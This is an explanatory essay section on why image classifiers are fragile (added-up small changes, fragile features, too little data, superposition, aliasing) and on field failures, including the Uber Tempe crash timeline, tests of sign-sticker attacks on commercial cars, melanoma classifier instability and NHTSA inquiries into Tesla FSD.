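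But a tradeoff seen in practice isn't necessarily inherent. The theorem assumes that no classifier is both robust and more than 95 percent accurate, which is probably false for photographs of everyday objects. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that in linear regression, adding correctly labeled perturbed examples to the training set can increase the error on ordinary inputs even when a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists. The paper also reports that robust self-training, which uses additional unlabeled data, improved both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with adversarial training alone.

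Ilyas and colleagues describe another case, in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training finds an accurate one that is fragile. Tsipras and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism, arguing that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may get some of their accuracy from fragile features and would lose that accuracy if they had to ignore those features.

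The critics have the better case that robustness need not reduce accuracy. The gap on the leaderboards is real, but it reflects current training methods and data. There is even less reason to expect a loss of accuracy from making models robust to everyday changes, since Cidon and colleagues made their phone classifier both more stable and slightly more accurate.

### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a training set can be large enough to learn an accurate classifier but too small to learn a robust one. They prove this for two classes of noisy inputs.

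Suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers. In class A, the numbers have averages of +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern, and class B has the same pattern with all signs reversed. Each number also includes noise with a standard deviation of 5, which largely hides its average. A classifier uses the 10,000 numbers from a single class A example as its weights, and the score of a new input is its weighted sum. New inputs from class A score about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, and those from class B score about −10,000, so the sign of the score almost always indicates the right class.

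However, the weights are mostly noise from the one training example, and their average size is about 4.07 instead of 1. An attacker who moves each number by 0.25 in the worst direction changes the score by 0.25 × 10,000 × 4.07, or about 10,200. This cancels the lead and makes the classifier wrong about half the time.

If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks to a tenth. The same attack then changes the score by about 2,500, and the standard deviation of the score falls to about 560, so the label stays the same. The true pattern was strong enough to withstand the attack, but the learner needed more examples to estimate it accurately.

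Schmidt and colleagues prove that, in their model, every learning method needs more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the theory. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47 percent of the test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87 percent, so the main difficulty was extending its robustness to new images. As they enlarged the SVHN training set, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy.

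The extra data needed depends on the kind of input, as the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also notes. Schmidt and colleagues give a second model in which every number is +1 or −1. A classifier can round each number back to +1 or −1 before using it, which removes any small perturbation, so it needs no extra examples. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and adding such a rounding step gave nearly the best robustness known at the time against changes of 0.1. MNIST is therefore an unusually easy case, and success on it may be weak evidence of robustness on photographs.

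This explanation is mainly about why robust training falls short. It doesn't imply that ordinary training on more images will make a model robust. Open-CLIP, for example, was trained on a huge set of images but is still not stable under small shifts.

### Features that share directions

The newest explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. Each feature corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more than 512 features if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition.

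Overlapping features interfere with one another. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, the network reads feature j as

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all other features i

where v_i · v_j measures the overlap between two directions. An ordinary image activates only a few features, so the extra terms are small. Suppose, though, that 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "cat" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, without adding anything that looks like a cat. As in the first explanation, many small changes add up, but here the overlaps determine which changes matter.

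Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 internal numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the training data, the networks used more superposition and, apart from one dip, were generally more vulnerable. Training the networks to resist adversarial examples reduced superposition, so the effect ran in both directions.

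The evidence from a full-sized image network is less direct because nobody can set its level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training, using a second network trained to break each version's internal numbers down into separate features and reconstruct the numbers from them. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But a network that no longer uses fragile features also has fewer features to store, so the result also fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation.

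In the last group of layers, an average of 126 features were active for clean images and 351 for adversarial examples from a multi-step search, but only 128 for those from the one-step search. This kind of interference may therefore matter more for some attacks than for others.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task where they could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer numbers than there are classes, so the classes overlap. They predicted the most damaging perturbation from these overlaps, and a search found nearly the same one, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical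 and random directions score 0. When the layer had one number per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The task also suggests why attacks transfer. When the inputs were unrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When certain classes tended to appear together, the networks arranged their classes in nearly the same way, and 98 percent transferred.

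Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs and narrowed the layer before the labels. When that layer had only two numbers to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between labels predicted how an attack affected the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. An attack that changed the judgment from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. But that network classified only 58.7 percent of clean images correctly. With ten numbers, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent and the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. The overlap between labels therefore explains attacks best in networks too narrow to classify images accurately.

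Larger networks can also pack their features into few dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues trained a network without a narrow layer but penalised large weights more strongly, it used fewer of its 384 dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it could be the main cause, but their evidence does not yet establish this.

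### Keeping every second value

None of these explanations predicts that moving a picture by one pixel should matter, since nobody chooses the shift to cause an error. It can matter because most networks shrink their internal grids by keeping only some of the values, often every second one. Without this step, the grids should simply move along with the picture, because the network slides the same filters over the whole image.

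*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with a row of eight values: 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling, a common operation, takes the larger value of each neighbouring pair and keeps every second result. In the table, the row wraps around at the ends, and the right-hand column starts from the same row moved one step to the left.

| Step | Original row | Shifted row |
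|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Larger value of each pair | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |

Up to the second step, the two rows contain the same values, shifted. The third step keeps the zeros in one row and discards them all in the other, so the average doubles. Many networks average the last grid just before computing the label scores.

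The sampling theorem, a standard result in signal processing, explains the problem. Capturing a pattern requires at least two samples for each cycle of its finest detail. With fewer samples, fine detail shows up as a false coarse pattern. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films. Engineers normally prevent it by blurring a signal before discarding samples.

Zhang adds this blur to networks. In the example, each value in the second step becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Keeping every second value then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The two results still differ, but both average 0.75.

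Each shrinking step makes the problem worse. MobileNetV2 reduces a grid of 224 by 224 to 7 by 7, a factor of 32. Only about one shift in 1,024, a shift by a multiple of 32 pixels in both directions, is therefore certain to move the values in the last grid by whole cells. Azulay and Weiss tested the effect of depth by training classifiers on the intermediate layers of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5 percent of the time with early layers and increasingly often with deeper ones.

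Blurring modestly improved ResNet50. Zhang reports that consistency under shifts rose by 0.8 to 2.1 points and accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the strength of the blur. This suggests that making a model more stable doesn't always make it less accurate.

*Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) points out that nonlinear steps also cause aliasing, so blurring before each shrinking step doesn't remove all of it or guarantee a stable output. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) shows that blurring isn't strictly necessary either. Its method uses the values themselves to choose which ones to keep. In the example, a rule that keeps whichever half has the larger total would give 1, 1, 1, 1 both times.

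Training could in principle make up for these flaws, because networks usually see each training photograph in many positions. Azulay and Weiss argue that this keeps labels stable only for images that resemble the training set, which would explain why labels hardly ever changed for the most typical photographs in their tests. New content at the edge of the picture is a separate cause of changed labels.

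### Where the explanations conflict

The explanations imply different remedies.

| Explanation | Failures it covers | What should help if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes add up | adversarial examples, but little effect of noise | models that respond less linearly |
| Geometry | errors near most inputs | almost nothing, since lower error barely increases the distance |
| Fragile features | adversarial examples and their transfer | removing or ignoring fragile patterns |
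| Too little data | poor robustness on new images | more data, combined with robust training |
| Superposition | adversarial examples and their transfer | less overlap between features |
| Discarded values | shifts and small changes of size | blurring, or a better choice of values to keep |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether enough data can make a classifier both accurate and robust. It can in the model by Schmidt and colleagues, but not in the one by Tsipras and colleagues, where the only clue that withstands small changes is right just 95 percent of the time. Both proofs are correct, so the dispute is about which model resembles photographs. People recognise everyday objects both accurately and robustly, which favours Schmidt and colleagues' model for clear pictures. Fine distinctions, such as between similar dog breeds, might depend more on faint clues.

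Researchers also disagree about whether fragility is a property of the data or of the network. Ilyas and colleagues describe a feature as robust or fragile for a given set of perturbations, regardless of which network uses it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how the network stores it.

The artificial examples show that either cause alone can make a model vulnerable. The classifier that averages 10,000 weak clues has no overlapping features, but an attack defeats it almost every time. In the task by Stevinson and colleagues, the network is vulnerable when it lacks room for all the classes, even though every input value is real evidence. Reducing superposition in a full-sized network without changing its training images could show how much each cause contributes, but Gorton and Lewis say no method for this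 exists yet.

Everyday failures are the least well explained. Discarded values can partly explain failures with shifts and with moving objects in video, but not those caused by compression and phone software, which alter an image without moving it. Under the accumulation argument, changes unrelated to the model's weights should matter only when the top labels have nearly equal scores. This fits most of the unstable phone photographs, where confidence was low, but not those where confidence differed sharply between phones.

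## Failures of vision systems in use

Most reported mistakes by vision systems in cars, clinics and schools reveal little about recognition robustness. Showing that a system lacks robustness requires two nearly identical images that it judged differently. A crash in fog or glare may show only that accuracy falls when the view is poor, and a single wrong judgment may involve an object that the system would misjudge in every photograph.

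In October 2025, a school's weapon-detection system raised an alert over a packet of crisps. The judgment was wrong, but nobody can tell whether it was unstable without knowing how the system judged neighbouring frames.

### The Tempe crash

One fatal crash produced a detailed record of an automated driving system's changing labels. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system that used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

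The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | several switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and left lane |
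| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

(The first label is uncertain, because NTSB gives it as "vehicle" in its timeline and as "other" in the text below.)

The system predicted where an object would go from its label and its previous positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no such goal to an object labeled "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Estimating motion requires at least two positions, and after each change the system had only one. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as a newly detected object, although she was walking steadily across the road.

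At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. When it changed her label to "bicycle" 0.3 seconds later, it placed her directly in the car's path, and the planned manoeuvre was no longer possible.

The car still did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it added the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

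Uber limited how hard the system could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, stopping from 45 miles per hour takes about 42 metres. According to the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, when the label first changed to "bicycle", and about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds, when the system detected the danger. Ignoring any delay in the software or brakes, the car could have stopped in time if the system had predicted her path correctly at 2.6 seconds, but not at 1.2 seconds.

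A steady label might not have saved Herzberg, because the system never labeled her a pedestrian. If it had kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle", it might have kept predicting that she would move along the left lane, as it did at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact. The NTSB also found that the system was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although a continuous "pedestrian" label could have led it to predict her path from her observed movement. The labels were both wrong and unstable, and the record does not show how much each fault contributed.

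After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes. This reduces the harm from a label change but doesn't make the labels more consistent. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the updated software and reported that it would have classified Herzberg correctly from about 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because the update included many other changes, the result doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the positions.

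The Tempe crash is weak evidence about image recognition. The NTSB attributes the first label to radar and all the later ones to lidar, not to the cameras, though it says elsewhere that the system combined all three sensors to classify objects. Herzberg and the car were also both moving, so successive inputs were not strictly near-identical. But the label went back and forth several times in 1.1 seconds while the object stayed the same, which is hard to explain by any real change.

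In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, NTSB names the operator's inattention, not the labels, as the probable cause. She failed to watch the road and the system because her phone distracted her, and according to Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, she was watching a video. NTSB lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to counter their growing complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

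### Stickers on road signs

Road signs allow a more direct comparison, since a tester can show a car the same sign with and without an alteration. Researchers have printed adversarial patterns on stickers and posters since at least 2017. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six such studies that worked on real signs. Some attacks hide a sign from the model, and others make it detect a sign that isn't there. Almost all the targets were research models. Only two of the six studies tested a car on sale to the public, and each tested only one.

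Even a sticker without an adversarial pattern can change a research model's judgment. Berghoff and colleagues searched for the position, size and angle at which a single ordinary sticker would do this to their two traffic-sign classifiers, and found that the classifiers had very low robustness. They expect carmakers' models to do better on average, because they trained the two classifiers with limited resources.

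Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which gives five pairs of car and sign. The researchers reproduced three attacks that hide signs from recognition systems (RP2, SIB and FTE). They had no access to the carmakers' software, so they made each attack with two open models. They ran each of the 30 combinations of pair, attack and model three times.

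They drove each car past the sign at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park in bright sunlight. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign, where the new limit begins. All the cars displayed every unaltered sign.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never succeeded. The other two, both against one car's recognition of stop signs, succeeded in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67 percent. The original studies had reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent for transfer between research models. FTE failed on all four cars, although its creators had reported that it worked on an unnamed commercial car.

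The two successes are clear evidence of a changed judgment. The car recognised the plain stop sign in all three trials and missed the stickered one in all three, although a person could still read it. The stickers are plainly visible, however, so the two signs do not look identical.

The failed attacks are less informative, because an attack that works half the time would still fail all three trials in one of every eight tests. The low speed may also have helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour but less than 4 seconds at 30, so the cameras had much longer to get one good view of the sign.

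### How a car's memory changes the result

One good view can be enough for a car to respond to a sign, because three of the four cars tested store a sign once they detect it. Wang, Xie and colleagues held up a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there, but the fourth, which recognised only stop signs, did not.

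Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each of them with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, but to make the car display a fake sign, it needs to succeed only once. If the chances are independent,

probability of hiding a sign = x^m

probability of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

If an attack has an independent 50 percent chance of fooling a vision system on each frame, then over five frames it has about a 3 percent chance of hiding a real sign, because it must succeed on every frame. It has about a 97 percent chance of making the system detect a sign that isn't there, because it only has to succeed once.

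Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a more detailed version of these formulas to research models, using the success rate measured at each distance. In the table, the attacker has full access to the model.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Calculated success against a car that stores signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The attacks' average success rate on six other research models was 39.1 percent per frame, but 12.6 percent with memory included. On those models, SIB's calculated success rate was 64.2 percent for creating fake signs and 12.4 percent for hiding signs.

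Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory of signs may be a major reason why the attacks failed on commercial cars. Their road tests only partly support this. The car that did not store signs resisted every attack, and the only car fooled by any attack did store them. Differences between the carmakers' recognition models must therefore matter too. Still, the formulas show that the share of misjudged frames can be a poor guide to what a driver experiences.

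### Do extra frames and sensors absorb the changes?

An error on a single image in a laboratory test may not matter in a car, because a car doesn't act on a single image. Its cameras may deliver 20 frames a second, and many cars have other sensors. If the label is wrong in one frame and right in the next four, software can ignore the label that differs.

The objection holds if errors are rare and independent. Suppose a classifier misjudges 3 percent of frames at random, and software takes a majority vote over five frames. The vote is wrong only if the classifier misjudges at least three of the five, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time.

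But the video studies showed that errors on neighbouring frames are not independent. If the same 3 percent average comes from 5 percent of scenes in which the classifier misjudges 60 percent of frames, the vote is wrong about 68 percent of the time in those scenes. The error rate over all scenes is then 3.4 percent, slightly worse than without voting.

Storing a sign after a single detection, instead of voting, makes the car less likely to miss signs but more likely to store false ones. With a 1 percent chance of a false detection at each of five moments, the chance of storing a sign that doesn't exist is about 4.9 percent. Engineers can require several detections before the car stores a sign, but the car is then more likely to miss signs that the camera recognises only briefly.

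Additional sensors help only if the software can use them when one fails. The Uber test car had ten cameras, eight radars and a lidar, although four close-range cameras were not in use. It tracked Herzberg until the crash, but after it changed her label, it could not use the track to predict her path. The car was a Volvo, and its built-in collision warning and emergency braking were also off. Uber and Volvo had considered these systems incompatible with Uber's self-driving system, because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber later resolved both problems and left the Volvo systems on during tests.

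The objection therefore holds for isolated misses in a system that keeps evidence from earlier frames. It doesn't cover scenes that the model misjudges repeatedly, or designs in which one false detection is enough to trigger an action. Many systems outside cars don't have a series of frames, because a person takes one photograph and gets one answer.

### Skin photographs in the clinic

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained classifiers to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The classifiers did at least as well as dermatologists on standard test sets. The researchers then checked whether the classifiers gave the same judgment on different pictures of the same lesion.

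Their main test set came from patients whom doctors at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco had referred for remote diagnosis. The staff had photographed 79 of the lesions more than once during the same visit. The classifier classified a lesion as melanoma if it gave that label a probability above 20.9 percent, a threshold chosen to match the share of melanomas that the dermatologists caught. For 24 of the 79 lesions, or 30 percent, it classified some photographs as melanoma but not others.

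Every lesion in the set was either a melanoma or a mole, so when two judgments of the same lesion conflicted, at least one was wrong. The 30 percent figure therefore measures instability as well as inconsistency. But it covers all the repeated photographs, and not all of them were nearly identical. Young and colleagues show several pairs that look much alike, but clinics often photograph a lesion from several angles and magnifications, with and without a dermoscope (a lighted magnifier for examining skin).

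A second test avoids this problem by altering a single photograph. The researchers changed its brightness and contrast, or rotated or mirrored it, which doesn't affect the correct diagnosis. At least one of these changes moved the judgment across the threshold for 16 of the 101 lesions in the same test set, so worst-case consistency for the tested changes was about 84 percent. Across all the test sets, between 6.5 and 22 percent of lesions got a wrong judgment on some version of the image.

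The changes in probability were mostly small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points, so many of the changed judgments probably came from lesions near the threshold. But the threshold separates a recommendation to investigate from reassurance, so even a small shift can have serious consequences for a patient.

The training data already included rotated images and images with altered brightness and contrast. Young and colleagues suggest that this wasn't enough because training covers only some of the infinitely many angles of rotation. They also averaged the model's predictions over several altered copies of each photograph. This did not improve how well the model ranked melanomas above moles, but that ranking doesn't measure whether the averaged judgments were steadier.

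The model's confidence was also an unreliable safeguard. On the veterans' hospital images, its confidence implied an accuracy of 90.7 percent, but its actual accuracy was 77.2 percent. A doctor who trusted only its confident judgments would have been misled more often than expected. Young and colleagues also trained versions that could decline to answer, but these were no better at declining the cases they would get wrong.

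The percentages come from research models, not products on sale, and the researchers did not prepare the models for use in any particular clinic. But Young and colleagues pointed out that AI tools already had approval for clinical use without reports of such tests.

Researchers more often report a fall in accuracy on harder images. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites an analysis of a 2019 skin-image competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy, the average over the diagnoses, fell from 82.0 percent on familiar kinds of images to 58.8 percent on a set that better reflected clinical variety. That fall matters for patients, but the two sets contained different lesions, so it doesn't show whether the algorithm gives the same judgment on similar images.

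### Regulators' inquiries and reported incidents

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software handles poor visibility. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone.

NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 and moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The inquiry now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

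Tesla's FSD allegedly fails to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras, and so fails to warn the driver in time. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software gave no alert about the cameras until immediately before impact, if it gave one at all. Tesla concluded that an update to FSD's detection of poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA also found additional crashes in similar surroundings in which FSD "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle ahead. Some of these crashes may involve a changed judgment, because FSD must have detected a vehicle before losing track of it. But if the glare or dust got worse in between, the two views were not nearly the same.

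In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would show how performance falls as conditions worsen. NHTSA also asks for video and vehicle logs from each crash, which might reveal whether the software's judgment changed from one frame to the next. Finally, it asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone.

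Another NHTSA inquiry concerns traffic violations. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reports that it covers 2.88 million Teslas and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the reports, cars entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that FSD failed to identify traffic signals correctly. Each case is a single mistake with no similar image for comparison, and some may not be recognition errors. A car can run a red light because it misjudged the colour, matched the signal to the wrong lane, or identified the signal correctly but planned badly.

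In other incidents, it is unclear whether the software was even involved. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver apparently told investigators he was asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that it was active. If FSD was active, the crash is a single failure to respond to an obstacle. Flashing lights and an unusual road layout might have made the scene difficult, but nobody has established that they did.

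An investigation can also end without establishing what the software detected. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low. A brief false detection would likely cause sudden braking on an empty road, but such braking can have other causes. NHTSA's finding concerns the danger to people and doesn't establish how often the cars detected something that wasn't there.

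### Why failure rates in use are hard to know

These cases do not provide a reliable failure rate. Ordinary use produces many pairs of similar images, particularly in video, but operators have little reason to check them for changed labels when nothing went wrong. A patient who is photographed only once never learns whether the system would have judged a second photograph differently.

Crash counts are a poor substitute for a detailed timeline. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's automated test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two more, passing pedestrians damaged it. In the other two, the test car struck something, though in one of those the operator had already taken over. These totals would not have revealed that the system lost a moving object's history when the object's label changed. The detailed timeline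 of the Tempe crash is available because the crash was fatal and investigators obtained the data.

Nine crashes in a fleet of millions could mean a high or a low failure rate, depending on how often the cars drove in fog or glare with FSD on. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but mileage alone won't show how much of the driving took place in poor visibility.

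Most of the systems are closed to outsiders. Commercial cars generally display a sign when the driver needs it, not each time they detect one, so Wang, Xie and colleagues could observe only the final result. They also agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car was which, so buyers can't look up which one was fooled every time by two attacks. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer* notes that the code for most models that diagnose skin cancer is not open, which limits outside tests.

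The incidents that become public are not a random sample either. Seven of the nine in NHTSA's visibility inquiry came from crash reports that manufacturers must file or from the media. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labeling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Even reported crashes can be hard to study. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three additional fatal US crashes in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was reportedly on, and question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records.

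Selective reporting can also exaggerate the danger. A crash involving a well-known brand attracts more coverage than thousands of uneventful trips, and a successful attack is easier to publish than a failed one. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on several cars, the success rate was about an eighth of the average reported in the original studies.
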